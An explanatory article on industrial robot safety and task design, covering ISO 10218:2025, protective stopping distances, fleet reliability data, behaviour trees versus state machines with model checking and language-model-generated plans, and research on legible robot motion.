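The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. For example, if the scanner contributes 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the safety controller 0.2 and the brakes 0.4, the total of 0.9 is just within level d. A cheaper scanner with a rate of 0.5 would raise the total to 1.1, which is over the limit. The standard also considers how the system is built and whether it detects its own faults.

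The emergency stop needs only level c, while the protective stop needs level d, probably because the emergency stop is a backup. It depends on somebody seeing the danger and reaching the button, and by then the automatic protection should already have worked.

### What changed in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d with a two-channel design for almost every safety function. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function, and a designer who wants a different level has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO (2025) marks the annex on performance requirements in Part 2 as normative, so designers who claim to follow the standard should treat it as binding.

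ISO (2025) lists the division of robots into two classes among the main changes to Part 1, which covers the robot itself. Class I is for robots too weak to be a significant hazard, and the standard includes a test of their maximum force. Class II covers all other robots, which means nearly all robots.

Universal Robots compared the two editions and counted 15 explicitly defined safety functions in the new Part 1, up from four. The three-position enabling switch, previously optional for arms that protect people by limiting their own force, is now mandatory. Starting and restarting require a safety-rated interlock. The mass and centre of gravity of the load become safety parameters, which makes sense because a heavier load takes longer to stop. Manufacturers must also assess whether a cyberattack could make the robot dangerous. The company sells robots, but it is well placed to describe the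 changes because one of its employees is the convenor of the ISO working group, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be safe for people to work beside. An arm that is safe when carrying a foam block could injure someone when carrying a bracket with sharp edges. Part 2, which covers the complete application, limits the force and pressure of contact with people, and distinguishes between trapping a person's hand against the bench and pushing their arm aside.

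The EU harmonised the standard under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, about four months before the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive. Robots already in use keep their original certification, so technicians will come across robots certified to either edition of the standard for years.

Part 2 does not fully cover the parts robot, because it excludes hazards from mobility when an arm sits on a mobile platform. The supplier therefore has to combine it with another standard for the platform, probably ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks. EVS's *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), the Estonian standards body's entry for a draft revision, gives "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of such a truck. ISO is also drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that are not trucks. In the meantime, somebody has to check what happens when the robot drives with its arm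 stretched out, because neither the arm nor the platform poses quite the same hazard on its own.

### How far away must the robot start to stop?

Suppose somebody walks towards the parts robot while it stands at the bench moving its arm. A laser scanner detects the person's legs, and the safety controller has to stop the arm before the person can touch it. The protective distance is the smallest distance between the person and the arm at which the stop may begin.

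ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification whose content ISO has moved into the new edition, calculates this distance by adding up everything that can shrink the gap. With some terms combined, the formula is

*S* = *v*(*t* + *b*) + *wt* + *d* + *C* + *Z*

| Term | Meaning | Value for the parts robot | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*(*t* + *b*) | How far the person walks at speed *v* during the reaction time *t* and the braking time *b* | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
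| *wt* | How far the arm moves at speed *w* before it starts to brake | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.05 m |
| *d* | How far the arm moves while braking | Half of 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.075 m |
| *C* | How far the person can reach ahead of the legs that the scanner detects | | 1.12 m |
| *Z* | Possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | 0.10 m + 0.02 m | 0.12 m |
| *S* | Protective distance | | About 2.0 m |

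Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, and the arm's movement adds only about 12 cm. A slower stop still requires more distance because the person keeps walking while the arm brakes. If worn brakes or a heavier load lengthened the braking time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the robot would need about 2.4 m, and a scanner still set to 2.0 m would trigger the stop too late. This is why OSHA recommends checking a robot's stopping performance periodically. Running the arm at half speed, so that it brakes in 0.15 seconds, would reduce the distance to about 1.7 m.

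The formula applies whatever the reason for the arm's motion, but only if the arm never exceeds 0.5 m/s. A safety function has to monitor the speed, because a limit set in the task layer is not a sufficient guarantee.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Everything so far assumes that a robot stays put when it loses power. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor or for the parts robot, whose wheels keep it upright, but not for a two-legged robot, which has to keep moving its joints to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written from the industry's perspective, argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid could be more dangerous than whatever prompted someone to press the button.

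A rough calculation supports this. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 28 times the usual speed limit in manual mode. A real robot's knees would buckle, so it would probably land more slowly, but it might weigh as much as an adult.

A better stop would have the robot crouch or sit down before the motors lose power, much like a long category 1 stop. However, this requires the motors and balance controller to be working. If either is faulty, the robot may have no safe way to stop, and people have to stay far enough away that it won't hit them if it falls.

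ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to the proposal for the standard, existing ISO standards do not cover these robots. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

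ISO listed the draft in June 2026 at stage 30.20, which means the committee was consulting its members on it. It normally still needs a wider vote before publication. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow. A factory that buys a humanoid now therefore has to rely heavily on its own risk assessment.

### How reliable is a sequence of steps?

A robot that stops safely may still fail at its task, so measuring its reliability requires counting how often it completes the task under stated conditions.

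If each of the parts robot's five steps succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that all five succeed is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For a task with twenty steps, the probability drops to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To complete 99% of its deliveries, the parts robot would need a success rate of about 99.8% at each step, and a robot with a twenty-step task would need about 99.95%.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps doesn't require the steps to be independent. The result is exact if the 99% for grasping comes from runs in which the robot had already driven to the store and located the part. It is a mistake to test the grasp separately, with the robot parked perfectly in front of the bin, because in daily use the robot may arrive 2 cm off, and the grasp will then fail more often than in the test.

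Retries can raise a robot's success rate considerably. Suppose a grasp succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot detects nine out of ten misses and tries once more with the same chance of success. The step then succeeds about 98% of the time. If the robot never detects a miss, the rate stays at 90% no matter how many retries it is allowed.

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate a test can show. If the parts robot makes 300 deliveries without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This is because a robot that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 deliveries without a failure.

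The independence of the trials matters. Three hundred deliveries of the same bracket on one sunny morning are closer to one trial than to 300 independent trials. A test in June will not show whether the low winter sun blinds the camera. A new version of the software also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, although people rarely restart the count.

Designers calculate a robot's rate of dangerous failures from data on its components and how they are combined, because establishing a performance level by observation alone would take too long. By the same arithmetic, a single robot would have to run for about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours.

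### Ninety-six robots for a day

Laboratory trials usually involve one or two robots, so they provide little evidence of how often things break in a large fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots packed phones, chargers and other items into boxes from 10:37 to 18:30 on one day, with an hour's break for lunch. They were controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) that was learning from their attempts. The robots completed 9,834 attempts and had 30 fault incidents, which affected 22 of them.

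Nineteen of the 30 incidents began with computing or network faults, and nine began with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. In the other two, a robot was not ready, for example because it was off. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to these incidents. It averaged one incident per 22 robot-hours, so a single robot working eight hours a day might have one roughly every three days.

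The faults were not independent either. Four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of each other because a host computer ran out of memory, and they stayed stopped for the rest of the run. An estimate that treated these as four independent faults would be misleading.

How much of the fleet a fault stops also matters. The researchers' software restarted only the affected robots. If every fault had instead stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, a replay of the day's records showed that the robots would have completed only 74% as many episodes as they actually did.

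A robot can work all day without a fault and still put the charger in the wrong place, so the 1.3% does not measure how often the robots packed boxes correctly. To measure that, the researchers tested the trained policy on two robots that had not contributed training data. It failed in two of 120 trials, a success rate of 98.3%. The researchers' method for calculating confidence intervals gives a plausible range of 94% to 99.5% for the true success rate. Packing takes six steps, placing five items and closing the box, so 98.3% for the whole task corresponds to about 99.7% for each step.

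This is a good result for a learned policy, and better than the 75% that people achieved when steering the robots remotely. But the conditions were favourable. Operators reset the scene after each attempt and watched over the robots' safety, and every robot was the same model. On a stool assembly task, the same method reached only 93.3%. A single day is also too short to measure how fast the finger pads wear out.

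### Why reliability cannot replace a safety function

A robot that almost never makes a mistake still needs a safety controller. A parts robot that completes 99.9% of its deliveries, which is better than any result in the fleet study, would fail about once every 50 hours if it made 20 deliveries an hour. Even if only one failure in a thousand endangered somebody, there would be one dangerous failure per 50,000 hours, which is 20 times the maximum rate for performance level d.

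The 99.9% may also be a poor measure of danger, because it comes from deliveries under normal conditions, and perhaps nobody reached into the tray during any of them. A policy that places brackets perfectly may never have encountered a hand there. The safety controller doesn't need to recognise the hand as long as its limits on speed and force hold. Those limits stay the same when the policy changes.

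A robot can also be very safe but hardly work at all. If the scanner on the parts robot stops it for every passer-by and for the occasional scrap of floating packaging film, nobody gets hurt, but the bench runs out of brackets. The safety controller is working correctly, and its performance level is unaffected, because unnecessary stops are not dangerous failures.

Over time, though, poor reliability can make the workplace less safe. Each jam or false stop brings somebody within reach of the arm, and more than half of the American deaths that Layne found involved maintenance. People who have to restart a robot 30 times a shift also start to look for ways to bypass the scanner. A technician who finds tape over the scanner should remove it and then find out why the robot kept stopping.

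## Writing the task as steps a person can read

The safety controller would let the parts robot leave the store with an empty gripper, because that endangers nobody. The task layer has to prevent it, so a technician who wants to know why the robot left without a part must be able to read the task. Engineers usually write a task as a script, a state machine or a behaviour tree.

A script is a list of commands that the robot carries out in order:

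```
drive to store
locate part
grasp part
drive to bench
place part
```

Anyone can read this script, and a careful reader will notice that nothing checks the gripper. Adding a check after the grasp and a loop to retry a failed grasp makes the script only a little harder to follow. Checking the gripper during the drive is more awkward, because each command normally finishes before the next one starts. A programmer has to split the drive into short stretches with a check after each, or run a second program at the same time. After a few years of such additions, the original five steps may be hard to find.

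### States and transitions

A state machine describes the task as a set of states, such as "driving to store", and the transitions between them. In the simplest kind, the robot is in exactly one state at a time, and an event such as arriving at the store triggers a transition to another state. A transition can also have a guard, a condition that must be true before the robot takes it.

This is the parts robot's task as a state machine, with a second try after a missed grasp:

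| State | Event | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to store | Arrived | | Locating part |
| Locating part | Part located | | Grasping part |
| Grasping part | Gripper closed | Part held | Driving to bench |
| Grasping part | Gripper closed | No part, first try | Locating part |
| Grasping part | Gripper closed | No part, second try | Stopped |
| Driving to bench | Part lost | | Stopped |
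| Driving to bench | Arrived | | Placing part |
| Placing part | Part placed | | Finished |

If the robot's screen shows "grasping part", the technician only has to read three rows to know everything that can happen next. Gaps are also fairly easy to find. For example, the table has no row for when the camera cannot find the part, so the robot would stay in "locating part" until somebody intervened.

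Each of these problems needs its own row, and some can occur in any state. To make the robot stop when its battery is critical, an engineer has to add five rows, one for each working state. If the engineer puts those five states inside a composite state, which is a state that contains other states, a single transition out of the composite state replaces the five rows.

### Ticks and return values

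Behaviour trees come from video games, where developers used them to control characters that no human was playing. The software sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree down its branches at regular intervals, for example ten times a second. A node that receives the tick does its job and immediately returns one of three values to its parent: success, failure or running. "Running" means the node has started something but not finished it.

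The nodes at the ends of the branches are actions and conditions. An action node makes the robot do something, such as grasp a part, and usually returns running for many ticks. A condition node checks whether something is true, such as whether the gripper holds a part, and returns success or failure at once.

The nodes above them pass the tick down. A sequence node ticks its children in order. It fails as soon as one fails, and succeeds if they all succeed. A fallback node also ticks its children in order, but it succeeds as soon as one succeeds, and fails if they all fail. Both return running as soon as a child does.

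On the next tick, an ordinary sequence continues with the child that was running. A reactive sequence starts again from its first child on every tick, so it rechecks any conditions at the front.

With these nodes, an engineer could write the parts robot's task like this:

```
Deliver part (sequence)
├─ Drive to store (action)
├─ Pick up part (fallback)
│  ├─ First try (sequence)
│  │  ├─ Locate part (action)
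│  │  ├─ Grasp part (action)
│  │  └─ Part held? (condition)
│  └─ Second try (sequence)
│     ├─ Locate part (action)
│     ├─ Grasp part (action)
│     └─ Part held? (condition)
├─ Carry part (reactive sequence)
│  ├─ Part held? (condition)
│  └─ Drive to bench (action)
└─ Place part (action)
```

### A missed grasp, tick by tick

Suppose the gripper closes beside the part on the first try and the robot gets hold of it on the second. At ten ticks a second, the delivery might go as follows (the times are illustrative):

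| Tick | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Drive to store" starts the wheels and returns running, so "Deliver part" also returns running |
| 2–200 | The same, while the robot drives |
| 201 | "Drive to store" succeeds. The tick passes through "Pick up part" and "First try" to "Locate part", which returns running |
| 211 | "Locate part" succeeds and "Grasp part" starts |
| 241 | "Grasp part" succeeds because the gripper has closed. "Part held?" finds a gap of 0 mm instead of 12 mm and fails, so "First try" fails. "Pick up part" moves on to "Second try", and "Locate part" starts again |
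| 251 | "Locate part" succeeds and "Grasp part" starts |
| 281 | "Grasp part" succeeds, and "Part held?" finds a gap of 12 mm and succeeds. "Second try" and "Pick up part" therefore succeed. "Carry part" checks the gripper again and starts the drive |
| 282–480 | On every tick, "Carry part" first checks the gripper and then ticks "Drive to bench" |
| 481 | "Drive to bench" succeeds and "Place part" starts |
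| 511 | "Place part" succeeds, and so does "Deliver part" |

The second try takes about four seconds, but the robot switches to it within a single tick, number 241. "Grasp part" succeeds in that tick even though the robot has missed the part, because the action only closes the gripper. Without the condition after it, the robot would have set off for the bench.

If the part fell out in the aisle at tick 350, "Part held?" would fail, and then so would "Carry part" and "Deliver part". But "Drive to bench" would still be running, and the robot may keep driving unless the tree halts it. In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, Ingrand (2025) treats this as one of the places where the meaning of a behaviour tree needs clarifying, and adds a setting that controls whether a node halts children that are still running.

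### What is easy to see and to change

The behaviour tree handles some problems that the state machine leaves out. If the camera cannot find the part, "Locate part" fails and the robot tries again. If the aisle is blocked, "Drive to store" fails and the delivery ends. The engineer did not have to add anything for either case. But the second try is pointless if the bin is empty, and "Pick up part" handles an empty bin and a missed grasp as the same failure. In a state machine, they can be separate events that lead to different states.

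A change to a tree often stays in one place. To make the robot stop when its battery is critical, for example, the engineer puts the whole task inside a reactive sequence that begins with the condition "Battery OK?". *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2023) shows that, because of this modularity, a robot task takes less work to program as a behaviour tree than as a state machine. Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2020), who studied how robotics projects use behaviour trees, also report that many people find trees easier to extend than state machines with composite states.

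A small change can still have a surprising effect. Suppose the technician wants the robot to call the operator after two missed grasps and adds "Call operator" as a third child of "Pick up part". If the call succeeds, "Pick up part" succeeds too, and the tree moves on as if the robot had the part. In this tree, the check in "Carry part" would stop the robot from leaving, but in general the new action needs a parent that turns its success into a failure. Ingrand does this in a tree for a drone. When the drone loses track of its position, it lands and then reports failure.

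A technician in front of a stopped robot can see what can happen next more quickly from the state machine. The tree shows more clearly how the steps fit together, and because its conditions are explicit, software can also work out what the robot would have done if one of them had been different.

### Comparing four ways to write a mission

*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) compares behaviour trees and state machines with two other formalisms, hierarchical task networks (HTNs) and Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN). In an HTN, a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions the robot can carry out. Companies use BPMN, a kind of flow chart with more than 200 elements, to describe office procedures.

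The researchers took 11 scenarios, including hospital deliveries, farming and warehouse work, from earlier papers and other sources, and modelled each in all four formalisms. Two researchers worked separately and then checked each other's models, and a third acted as reviewer. They scored how well each formalism supports nine needs, such as reacting to events, waiting and working with people. They then asked 83 experts for comments. Of these, 29 replied, and the researchers followed up with four of them in more detail.

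| Formalism | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | Reacts well to changing conditions | "Failure" can mean a false condition or an action that went wrong |
| State machine | Distinguishes clearly between events and between errors | Needs many transitions for events that can occur in any state |
| HTN | States what must be true before and after a task | Cannot express reactions to events during the mission |
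| BPMN | Shows waiting, timing, messages and people's own tasks | Detailed missions lead to large diagrams |

The double meaning of "failure" can cause serious problems. In one of the scenarios, a robot is supposed to start a recovery action when its thrusters fail. If the recovery action also fails, the fallback node above it receives the same value as if the thrusters were working, so the robot continues its mission.

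Filippone and colleagues think behaviour trees are harder for non-experts to follow, because readers have to simulate the ticks in their head to know what the robot will do. State machines and BPMN show the order of events more directly. The researchers recommend combining formalisms, for example BPMN for a whole delivery round that involves people and a behaviour tree for each robot's part of it.

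The experts mostly agreed with the comparison, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they had written works it draws on and had to justify a rating in writing only if it was neutral or lower. The researchers concede that this rule about justifications may have encouraged higher ratings. The judgement about readability is also not based on tests with readers. The study left out simple fixed sequences, such as picking up and placing an object, so its findings apply better to a robot with several jobs than to the parts robot.

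A draft listed a problem that matters to technicians, the difficulty of tracing failures from deep in the tree, as a weakness of behaviour trees. The researchers removed it from the list after talking to an expert, because the problem affects all four formalisms.

### How well people read and edit behaviour trees

Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which end users worked with both behavior trees and state machines (*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*). Participants rated the two almost equally for comprehension, both above the midpoint of a five-point scale. State machines scored slightly higher for usability, and the missions were about equally correct. The researchers conclude that end users need basic training in both. The experiment used a different editor for each, Groot for behavior trees and FlexBE for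 state machines, so the small difference in usability may come from the editors.

In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can build a behavior tree. Sixty participants, mostly engineering students and software developers, watched a five-minute video and practised for five more. They then had 15 minutes for each of three tasks with a simulated robot, such as setting a table. A good solution needed around 15 nodes, as many as the parts robot's tree has.

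Each tree received a score based on how far the robot got, how much it moved and how complicated the tree was. A tree that failed at once and did nothing would score 0, and the best result by any participant scored 100. People averaged 30 when working by hand and 91 with an AI assistant.

One participant wrote "Hard to grasp how BT [behaviour tree] works", and another took a while to understand fallback nodes. Participants did better with each task, and those who already knew behaviour trees did better from the start, so people can evidently learn to use them. But most participants were already comfortable with programming, and a technician who isn't may need more training than a five-minute video.

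Both experiments are about writing a task, which is harder than reading one. They don't show how quickly a technician can find a fault using a tree that someone else wrote.

### Proving what a tree can do

Reading a behaviour tree or testing it on a robot covers only some of the ways a mission can go. Ingrand's software translates a tree into a formal model, a mathematical description precise enough for a program to examine every case.

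In the model, each node becomes a small state machine. It waits for its parent to tick it, does its job and then enters a state for success, failure or running. For the check before execution, the model allows a condition to return success or failure at any time, and an action to return any of the three results. A program called a model checker works out every combination of states that the tree can reach. If a property holds in all of them, the checker has proved it. Otherwise, it produces a counterexample, a series of steps that leads to a state where the property fails.

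One of the properties that Ingrand proved for a drone is that whenever the battery check finishes and the battery is critical, the drone will eventually try to land. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is roughly:

□((battery = critical ∧ check finished) ⇒ ◇ landing action ticked)

The square means "always", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies" and the diamond means "now or at some later time". That later time could be an hour away, so Ingrand also proved a stricter version in which the landing action receives its tick within two ticks.

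The checker also found a counterexample in which a Mars rover from earlier research unfolds its solar panels during a storm. An engineer could easily miss this when reading the tree, because each branch may look sensible by itself.

Ingrand can also run the model on the robot in place of the usual behaviour tree software. The engine calls the real code for each action and condition. Properties proved in advance still hold because the robot follows the same model that the checker examined. An engineer can add monitors to detect further problems during the mission. When Ingrand introduced random battery and positioning faults, the drone landed as intended.

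The number of states limits what the checker can handle. The drone's tree, with 38 nodes, has about 49 million states, and computing them took 76 minutes on a server with 256 GB of memory. A navigation tree from Nav2 has about 172 million and took over an hour and a half. Branches that run in parallel are particularly hard to check because the checker has to consider every order in which their steps can occur. Ingrand's software also cannot recheck a tree that changes while the robot is working.

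A proof covers only what is in the model. For the parts robot, a useful property would be that it never drives towards the bench unless "Part held?" has just succeeded:

□(drive to bench ticked ⇒ last result of part held = success)

This is true of the tree above. But if the code behind "Part held?" only checks whether the gripper is closed, the robot can still arrive without the part, even though the proof is valid.

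### Trees written or selected by language models

Common behaviour tree software stores a tree as text, which means language models can write one, so a technician may soon have to read trees that no person wrote.

The language model had a limited role in the study by Styrud and colleagues. It translated the user's description of the goal into conditions, such as the fork being beside the plate. The screen then showed a picture of the result for the user to confirm. A planner built a behaviour tree to meet those conditions, and the language model added missing requirements if the planner got stuck. Optimisation algorithms tried to improve the tree in simulation. The user could edit the tree, run it one tick at a time and watch the nodes change colour as they succeeded or failed.

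After a person had set the goal, the AI scored 88 on its own and 91 when the person stayed involved, a small but statistically significant difference. Some participants were too suspicious of the AI, rejecting a suggestion that would have solved the task and then failing to solve it themselves. The system used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so a current model would probably need less correction.

In *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the whole plan as a state machine. Software then checks the plan against a description of the robot's capabilities before the robot carries it out. On navigation tasks, the method produced valid plans more often than BTGenBot, which generates behaviour trees, especially when the language model received no examples. The researchers argue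 that states and transitions are closer to ordinary language than a behaviour tree's ticks are. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it compares two complete systems rather than the notations alone. The state machine plans also contain "sequential" and "recovery" blocks that work much like a behaviour tree's sequence and fallback nodes, so the two notations are more similar than their names suggest.

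In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) give the language model less freedom. People write behaviours such as "follow a person" in advance, and the model selects one that fits the user's command. The software then checks conditions such as the battery level before the robot starts. In real-world tests, the robots turned commands into the right actions about 94% of the time. A 6% failure rate would be high for a factory, but the robot can only choose among behaviours that somebody has tested.

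These checks catch different mistakes. If a language model's plan had the parts robot weld a bracket, a check against the robot's capabilities would reject it. The same check would accept a plan that leaves out "Part held?", because the robot can drive with an empty gripper. Catching that mistake requires someone to simulate a missed grasp or state the property for a model checker. The checker took about half a second to compute the states of the small Mars rover model, so model checking could be practical for short plans even just before the robot starts.

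### Are behaviour trees inherently understandable?

Styrud and colleagues list readability among the main advantages of behaviour trees. Ghzouli and colleagues call them "purportedly" easy to understand, and Ingrand calls such praise questionable and somewhat subjective. The parts robot's tree is easy to follow, but it has only 15 nodes and does a single job, and each node type is explained above it.

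Even a small tree can mislead a reader who doesn't know which software runs it, because the same drawing can run differently in different libraries. Filippone and colleagues point out that the two most widely used libraries have different defaults. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a sequence resumes where it left off, while in PyTrees it starts again from the first child. If the parts robot's tree used the PyTrees default, "Drive to store" would receive every tick first, and the robot would turn back soon after leaving for the bench.

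Size is another problem, though perhaps a less common one than expected. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) found that most of the projects it sampled used shallow trees of moderate size, so the good reputation of behaviour trees rests largely on small ones. In a tree with several hundred nodes, a technician has to collapse most branches and rely on the branch names. A live display that colours each node by its last result, as Ingrand's does, helps the technician find the active branch.

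Trees also don't show how nodes share data. Many implementations use a blackboard, a shared store where any node can write a named value and any other node can read it. "Locate part" might write the part's position there for "Grasp part" to use. If an engineer later adds a node that looks for the tray and saves its position under the same name, the gripper will reach for the wrong place, even though the grasping branch has not changed. Some implementations make nodes declare their inputs, so a technician can at least see which values to check.

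Filippone and colleagues found that waiting, time limits and communication with people or other robots are usually in the code of individual actions, the leaves of the tree. A technician who sees "Drive to bench" in the tree cannot tell how long the robot will wait behind a parked trolley before it gives up. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the wait a separate node, though this makes the tree larger.

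A leaf can also contain a learned policy. If "Grasp part" is a neural network, the tree still shows when the network was in control, but not why it closed the gripper beside the part. "Part held?" should remain a separate, hand-written condition that measures the gap between the fingers. If the network's own report is the only check, a false report of success will send the robot to the bench without the part.

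## Making the robot's next action predictable to people nearby

A technician with a laptop can see in the behaviour tree that "Grasp part" comes next. Somebody refilling a bin in the store has to work out which bin the arm is heading for just by watching the arm, and ideally they can tell before they reach into that bin.

People usually predict a robot's next action by assuming that it moves efficiently, an idea psychologists call the principle of rational action. If the robot's arm moves straight towards the left bin, that bin is probably its goal, because the same path would be an inefficient way to reach the bin on the right.

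Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches the path that someone who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the path. These two properties can conflict, though engineers had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

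### The expected path and the inferred goal

The formulas for both properties need a cost *C*, a number for how inefficient a path looks to the observer. The simplest cost is the path's length. If the arm starts at *S* and the observer knows that its goal is *G*, the observer expects the cheapest path:

expected path = arg min *C*(*ξ*), over all paths *ξ* from *S* to *G*

Here "arg min" means the path with the lowest cost. A path's predictability score is exp(−*C*(*ξ*)), which falls quickly as the cost rises.

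An observer who doesn't know the goal sees only *x*, the part of the path from *S* to the arm's current position *Q*. The inferred goal is the one with the highest probability given *x*:

inferred goal = arg max *P*(*G* | *x*), over all possible goals *G*

*P*(*G* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−[*C*(*x*) + *V*(*Q*, *G*) − *V*(*S*, *G*)])

*P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the arm moved, and *V* is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. The expression in square brackets is the detour, the cost the robot has already wasted if *G* is its goal. A goal that implies a large detour is improbable. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

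The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts for a time *T*:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) could be *T* − *t*, for example, so that early clues count most.

### Reaching for one of two bins

Suppose two bins stand 40 cm ahead of the parts robot's gripper, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot needs a part from the right-hand bin. The shortest path is a straight line of 41.2 cm. A clearer path, 44.1 cm long, first moves diagonally until the gripper is directly in front of the right-hand bin, then goes straight ahead.

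When the gripper has moved 10 cm forward along the straight line, it has made no detour if it is going to the right bin, and a detour of only 1.6 cm if it is going to the left one. On the clearer path, the detours are 2.9 cm and 9.0 cm. If every 3 cm counts as one unit of cost, and both bins seemed equally likely at first, an observer should give the right bin these probabilities:

| Distance forward | Shortest path | Clearest of the two paths |
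|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 63% | 88% |
| 20 cm | 81% | 94% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 98% |

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for these four rows, the legibility score is about 0.65 for the straight line and 0.75 for the swing. The swing's predictability score is 38% of the straight line's, so someone who already knew which bin the robot would use might wonder what was wrong with the robot. The swing's extra 3 cm adds about 0.06 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

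Exaggeration doesn't always help. If there were a third bin between these two, the clearest path to it would be a straight line, because any swing would point to one of its neighbours. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, also found that optimising for legibility can push a path closer to an obstacle. The parts robot's swing to the right would bring its gripper nearer to anyone standing on that side.

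### What observers guessed

The original experiment, which Dragan and Srinivasa report in detail, tested whether people see the difference between a direct reach and an exaggerated one. The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached in one of these ways for one of two objects close together.

Some participants knew the robot's goal. They drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than exaggerated ones. Other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. They scored 0 for a wrong guess and more for a faster correct one. The average score was 6.75 for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones, while guessing at random moments would have given 2.5.

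Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation. For HERB, the direct path did not match people's expectations better. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas work only as well as the cost *C* captures what people consider efficient, and newcomers evidently disagree about that for an unfamiliar machine. People who work with the parts robot every day should agree more, although the researchers' early work on familiarity found that practice helped less when the motion was unnatural.

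A second experiment tested how much exaggeration is useful. The researchers capped the path's cost at different levels and analysed the guesses of 297 people watching the dot. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who watched the path with a cap of 320 were less confident than those who watched the one with a cap of 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was going for neither object, so a robot that swings its arm too far may look broken.

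Learned policies can also produce legible motion, but choosing the right degree of legibility is still a problem. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes an earlier system, *Legibility Diffuser*, that steers a neural network towards clearer motion. People have to tune the strength of this effect by hand, and the system doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is, so it might exaggerate a reach towards the only bin in sight.

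### When the observer is moving too

In a corridor, a robot's destination may be obvious, and knowing it may not help people nearby. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a 2 m wide hallway to put stickers on a board at each end, while a robot drove towards them at 0.33 m/s. Each person encountered five versions of the robot's software, which differed in what its motion was meant to convey.

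For each encounter, the researchers calculated how long before the closest approach the two were already on course to pass with at least 0.8 m between their centres. Participants also rated the robot's competence from 1 to 9:

| What the motion made clear | Time in hand | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging from both their movements | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
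| A side chosen at random in advance | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| The robot's destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Showing which side the robot would pass on gave people about an extra second, while showing its destination did no better than ordinary collision avoidance. The parts robot would therefore be more useful to people nearby if it moved early and visibly to one side of the aisle than if it took a path that made it obvious it was going to the bench.

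The time in hand is an imperfect measure of prediction, because a robot that gets out of the way early scores well even if the person has not predicted what it will do. The researchers also chose the measure after the experiment. Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and these ratings did not differ significantly among the five versions.

Goyal and colleagues then tested three of the versions on another 45 people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The two versions that adapted their passing side still gave people more time, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds compared with 0.81 for ordinary collision avoidance. The distracted participants rated all three about the same, so a factory that judged these robots only by questionnaire would have missed the benefit.

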